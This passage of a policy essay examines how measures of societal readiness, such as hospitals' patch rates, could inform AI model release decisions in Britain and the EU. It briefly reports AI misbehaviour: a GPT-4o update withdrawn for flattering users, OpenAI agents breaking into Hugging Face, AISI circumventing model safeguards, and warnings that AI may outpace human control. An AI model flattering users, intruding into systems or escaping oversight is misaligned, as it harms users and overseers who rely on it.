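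Some indicators are too indirect to trigger a restriction. A jump in the number of public payment tools, for example, could prompt the Bank of England to ask banks what their agents are doing, and the answers could justify action. Gandhi and colleagues hope developers will use their country assessments before release, but describe the framework as a preliminary input to a broader risk assessment.

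### The adaptation buffer

An adaptation buffer is the time between the discovery that AI has a dangerous capability and the point when almost anyone can use it. The policy researcher Helen Toner used the term in 2025 to argue that governments should spend this time preparing, since they can only delay a capability's spread. Gandhi and colleagues cite a similar argument by Bernardi and others, who expect restrictions on individual models to become less effective as training gets cheaper and as more powerful systems appear without safeguards.

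The developer controls the time between discovering the capability and releasing the model. After release, much depends on how quickly others produce open-weight models with the same capability. The AI Security Institute estimates that this takes four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

A measure of readiness can show how long a buffer society needs:

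Months needed = (target share − present share) / improvement per month

Suppose 40% of hospitals install urgent fixes within a week, the target is 80%, and the share rises by 5 percentage points a month. The hospitals would need eight months to reach the target. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared four to seven months after the closed one, they would be one to four months late. The developer could delay its release, or the government could pay for more technicians. If the share rose by 10 points a month, the hospitals would be ready in four months.

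Delaying the closed model may not delay the open one by the same amount. A company that trains its open model on the closed model's answers would have to wait for them, but a company with its own research could continue. A government should therefore plan for the shortest plausible buffer.

Models also keep improving while defenders prepare for them. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every eight months or faster. An eight-month programme might therefore prepare hospitals for the model that prompted it but not for its successor. The government would have to repeat the measurement for each major advance rather than treat the first success as permanent.

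A rule that delayed release until 80% of hospitals were ready, with no final date, would let a slow health service hold back a useful model indefinitely. A government could instead set both a readiness target and a final date, and publish the reasons if it missed the target. During the delay, hospitals and software companies could have access to the model, which would be their best tool for finding and repairing their own weaknesses.

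The discovery of weaknesses in widely used encryption in late 2026 led to something close to a real adaptation buffer. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December the US government said AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptographic systems in current use. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found such weaknesses and was working with the government. The companies withheld their methods, which gives organisations time to switch to newer encryption. An obvious measure of readiness would be the share of banks, hospitals and government systems that have switched.

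### Whether societal evidence has changed a release

There appears to be no public record of a frontier model's release changing because a measure of a country's resilience crossed an agreed threshold. But developers and governments have changed releases because of harm they had seen or feared.

| Case | What changed | Evidence behind the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app's developer to stop processing Italian users' data | Concern about risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people |
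| GPT-4o, 2025 | OpenAI withdrew an update within days | Users' reports that the model had become too flattering |
| Character.AI, 2025 | The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s | A teenager's death and pressure from regulators |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software | A leap in the model's hacking ability |

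The decisions in the Replika and Character.AI cases came closest to using societal evidence, since both concerned the product's users, but neither was based on an estimate of how many users were dependent. The GPT-4o case shows that a developer can withdraw a change quickly when it still has the previous version and controls the servers. Users' complaints were enough to prompt the withdrawal because the problem showed up in ordinary conversations within days, whereas a gradual loss of skill would not show up this way.

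Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview followed the logic of an adaptation buffer. The company judged that defenders needed a head start, based mainly on evidence of what the model could do. A resilience measure would have added information about which organisations most needed access and when they had done enough to make a wider release safer.

Governments have also changed who gets access to models for reasons other than a measure of society's readiness. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reports that a Commons committee cited US restrictions on Anthropic's latest models, and later limits on access to OpenAI's, as evidence that Britain might not be able to count on its allies for technology.

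AISI may have persuaded a developer to delay a model because of evidence about fraud or emotional dependence, but the public would have no way to know. In answer to a parliamentary question published by Parallel Parliament, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government does not give a running commentary on which models it is testing.

### Harm that appears late or has many causes

Evidence of harm usually appears after a model's release, which is a serious objection to using it to decide whether to release the model. The objection applies less to measures of preparedness. For effects that depend on use, a developer can release a model in stages, perhaps starting with 1,000 users and expanding only if the results stay within agreed limits. A small stage can miss rare harms. Suppose a companion feature causes a severe mental health crisis in one user in 10,000. The chance of seeing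 at least one case is about 10% among 1,000 users and about 95% among 30,000. Because some people would have a crisis anyway, researchers would also need a comparison group without the feature.

The first users must resemble the people who will use the product later. Software engineers who volunteer for early access may reveal security flaws, but they won't show how a lonely teenager responds to an AI companion. If ethics rules prevent a trial with teenagers, the developer could limit the feature to adults until there is other evidence that it is safe for teenagers.

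Staged release works poorly for effects that take years to appear. Engineers might lose the ability to run a power network by hand only after a long time, and no developer will wait a decade to see whether that happens. Regulators could instead set conditions on use, such as regular practice without AI, and test staff every year. Withdrawing the model after staff have lost their skills could be more dangerous than leaving it in place.

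Agreeing on the triggers before release makes a bad result harder to explain away. By the time harm appears, a company has customers to lose, and users may be attached to the product. Losing an AI companion can itself cause distress, so a good trigger would include a notice period and support, except when the danger is immediate.

It is also hard to trace harm to one model. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre that month than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The rise might reflect more attacks, better detection or a greater willingness to report. The figure does not show which models were involved or how quickly the victims recovered.

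It would be unreasonable to withdraw one company's model on that evidence alone. Officials would want stronger evidence before restricting a particular model, such as records from several attackers' computers or a rise in harm only where that model was available. But a government could pay for faster repairs to old systems, or ask every developer of a model above a certain level of cyber capability to tighten its safeguards, without tracing the cause so precisely.

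Developers could make causes easier to identify by staggering releases at random. If half of a group of similar towns got a new payment agent three months before the rest, researchers could compare mistaken payments in the two groups. This works for a feature that mainly affects its own users, but not for hacking, because an attacker in one town can use the model against a hospital in another.

Harm can also come before release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States began during companies' research and testing, before the public had access to the models. A rule about release would have applied too late to prevent them, so governments would also need to decide how prepared outside organisations should be before a company runs its riskiest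 tests.

### Open weights and a global market

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model because people keep copies on their own computers. Monitoring could still show that an open-weight model was causing harm, and the government could strengthen defences, but the evidence would come too late to change the release decision.

One response is to demand more evidence before an irreversible release than before a reversible one. A company could first offer a model through its own servers, watch for harm and publish the weights only if the results stayed within agreed limits. This approach might miss some harms, because people can remove safeguards from an open-weight model and use it unmonitored. Researchers would also need to test versions without safeguards before the company published the weights.

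When one company delays releasing a model, defenders may gain only a month before a competitor releases a similar one. A readiness measure helps show whether they would use that time. Even a short delay could protect many patients if hospitals are repairing their systems quickly, but it would only postpone attacks if they are doing nothing.

National readiness is also a poor guide to a global release. If a developer offers a hacking model only in countries where 90% of hospitals are ready, a criminal in one of those countries can still attack a hospital in a country where only 30% are ready. For cyberattacks, the developer should therefore consider readiness in every country an attacker can reach, including those where the model isn't sold.

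Country-specific limits make more sense when most of the harm falls on the user. A company could turn off companion features for teenagers in one country, or require human approval for payments where banks can't reverse mistakes. Some people would get around the limits by faking their location, but the limits could still reduce harm.

### Resilience as an excuse for weak safeguards

Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a model may need less attention in a well-defended country, but acting on this could cancel the benefit of better defences. In the hospital example, the government would accept 20 long interruptions to emergency care. If 95% of hospitals could recover within a day, the same limit would allow 400 attacks, twice as many as before. A developer could cite the hospitals' improvement as a reason to weaken its safeguards, and patients would be no safer despite the public spending.

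A one-way rule would prevent this. Every model with a given capability would need a minimum set of safeguards, and evidence about readiness could only make them stricter. The drawback is that strict safeguards also block legitimate work. For example, a hospital's security team may need help with the same techniques that an attacker would use. Giving such teams vetted access would reduce this problem without weakening the safeguards for everyone else.

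An independent body would also have to measure readiness, since developers and ministries both have a stake in the result and could choose an easy exercise. Publishing the method beforehand and the results afterwards would make this harder.

### Who can stop a release in Britain

In Britain, the developer usually makes the final decision about release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Its access also depends on other governments. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

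An institute can test a model without having the power to make its developer act on the results. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie notes that the institute can advise a developer to reduce a risk but cannot compel it to. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an exchange in which a member of the House of Lords said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch. The member objected that Anthropic had launched them anyway and asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch.

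The effort needed to get around a model's safeguards is more informative for release decisions than whether the safeguards have a weakness. AISI found weaknesses in every system it had tested by late 2025, so a rule against releasing any model with a weakness would have blocked them all. But for some kinds of malicious request, it found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed between two models released six months apart. A government could require a minimum level of effort, and raise it where hospitals or DNA suppliers were poorly prepared.

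In January 2026 an MP or peer asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model's release if AISI found a serious risk that it would help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Narayan replied that AI should be regulated at the point of use and referred to sector-specific laws, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Regulating at the point of use suits a bank's use of a payment agent, but it is much weaker against a criminal who downloads a model and ignores regulators.

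Pressure for a stronger approach grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan said at the Labour Party conference in September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Even if he is right, a foreign company could still release a model to British users.

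### The Commons report and the November letter

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and made recommendations for closing each one. Four of the gaps bear directly on release decisions:

- **Acceptable risk:** Britain has not defined which harms are acceptable or set thresholds for risk.
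- **Evidence before release:** developers do not have to show that a model is safe before they release it.
- **Power to stop:** the government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
- **Irreversible release:** safeguards for releases that nobody can undo are insufficient.

The committee concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide what risks society should accept, and that research institutions would inform that decision. The same division is right for societal evidence, because AISI can estimate how many hospitals would fail but has no mandate to decide what number the country should tolerate.

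The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also wants to close gaps in access to models, independent checks of safety claims, controls on companies' internal use of models, and incident reporting. It said Britain may need a combination of targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It called on the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together.

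None of the ten gaps is specifically about whether hospitals, banks or other services could cope with the harm, though incident reports would supply some of the evidence on this. A company could provide excellent evidence about its model, and the government could have the power to stop the release, without anyone knowing whether the country was ready for it. A definition of acceptable risk would need to cover the country's preparedness as well as the model.

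The closest thing to a government response came 12 days later, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, asked how the government would improve the country's defences. Burnham set out four principles, which Byrne said echoed many of the report's own:

1. People must control AI at every level, notice when it goes wrong and be able to intervene.
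2. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies.
4. AI must serve good purposes, with developers concentrating models in the hands of good actors and keeping them from bad ones.

The last principle is relevant to deciding who gets a model, and the first implies some power to intervene. Burnham presented the principles as the start of a conversation before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He did not give a threshold for acceptable risk or say which body could stop a release. The government normally has two months to reply formally to a committee's report.

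Burnham also read out parts of the letter AISI's directors had sent him the day before. In those passages, de Zoete and Burnikell warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They were highly uncertain, but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports a warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

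These warnings concern AI development and control, and the passages contain no measure of how well society would cope. They still affect how a government should use such measures, because if safety methods might fail and capabilities might advance quickly, it makes sense to start improving hospitals' defences before a test shows that a particular model is dangerous. The letter also shows that AISI can influence a prime minister without having power over a developer.

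### EU law and sector regulators

The European Union has stronger powers over developers. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must test their models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. If the European Commission has serious concerns, it can ask a developer under Article 93 to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that does not comply.

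Exposure already helps determine which models face these duties under the Act. When the Commission considers whether to designate a model as having systemic risk, it can take the number of users into account. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This is a rare legal threshold based on a model's reach, though it triggers extra duties and does not block a release.

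The EU's code of practice goes further towards linking release decisions to conditions in society. Developers that sign it agree to set criteria for acceptable systemic risk before deciding whether to proceed. It also directs them to consider conditions outside the model, such as the balance between attack and defence and the vulnerability of particular groups. One of its suggested safeguards is to widen access in stages as evidence comes in. But each developer proposes its own criteria, and the code does not specify what share of hospitals must be ready.

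Sector regulators can act on narrower evidence. If a bank failed an exercise, a financial regulator could restrict its use of payment agents, even if the model remained on sale. This would be more proportionate than banning the model for everyone, because the weakness might lie in the bank's procedures. The bank could regain permission by passing a second exercise.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has powers over chatbots covered by the Online Safety Act. In a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a minister said that Ofcom could fine companies up to 10% of their revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In a later Commons exchange published by Westminster Brief, a minister said the Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given the government powers to bring other chatbots within rules on illegal content. In reply, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that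 AISI's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

Regulators that oversee how AI is used can deal with some of the harms that tests before release miss, but their powers cover only part of the chain from developer to user. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain and that the law does not target those who create and shape the systems. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the committee that Ofcom's powers over AI apply to deployment and particular uses, within the sectors Parliament has assigned to it.

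AISI could help by passing its findings to Ofcom. A minister told a committee that the two often speak, according to a UK Parliament transcript. If AISI found that an AI companion was causing severe dependence among teenagers, Ofcom could check whether the company had broken its legal duties. But a harmful feature isn't necessarily illegal, so Ofcom might still have no grounds to act on evidence that worries AISI.

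### What developers' safety frameworks say

In their safety frameworks, developers set out which capabilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards they will apply. According to Gandhi and colleagues, companies' pre-release assessments rely heavily on model evaluations and limited threat modelling. Microsoft, in its framework, and Google DeepMind, in its approach to evaluation, both recognise that harm also depends on users and social conditions, but recognising this is not a commitment to delay a release when those conditions are poor.

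OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gave society's ability to recover a limited role. In choosing which risks to track, the company considered whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. It was judging types of harm, not measuring how well a particular country could respond. The same version removed persuasion from the tracked risks and left it to other company policies.

The framework also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say so publicly and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the danger. Conditions outside the company could therefore weaken its safeguards. A similar clause could make safeguards stricter when evidence showed that hospitals or banks were unprepared.

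A company could adopt such a clause without a new law. It might promise to give hospitals and software suppliers access to a new hacking model three months before the public, and to extend that period to six months if an independent exercise showed that fewer than 80% of hospitals were ready. Customers and competitors would know the terms in advance. The company would need a recent readiness figure from each country where it planned to protect hospitals, and a government that wanted the extra time would have a reason to provide one.
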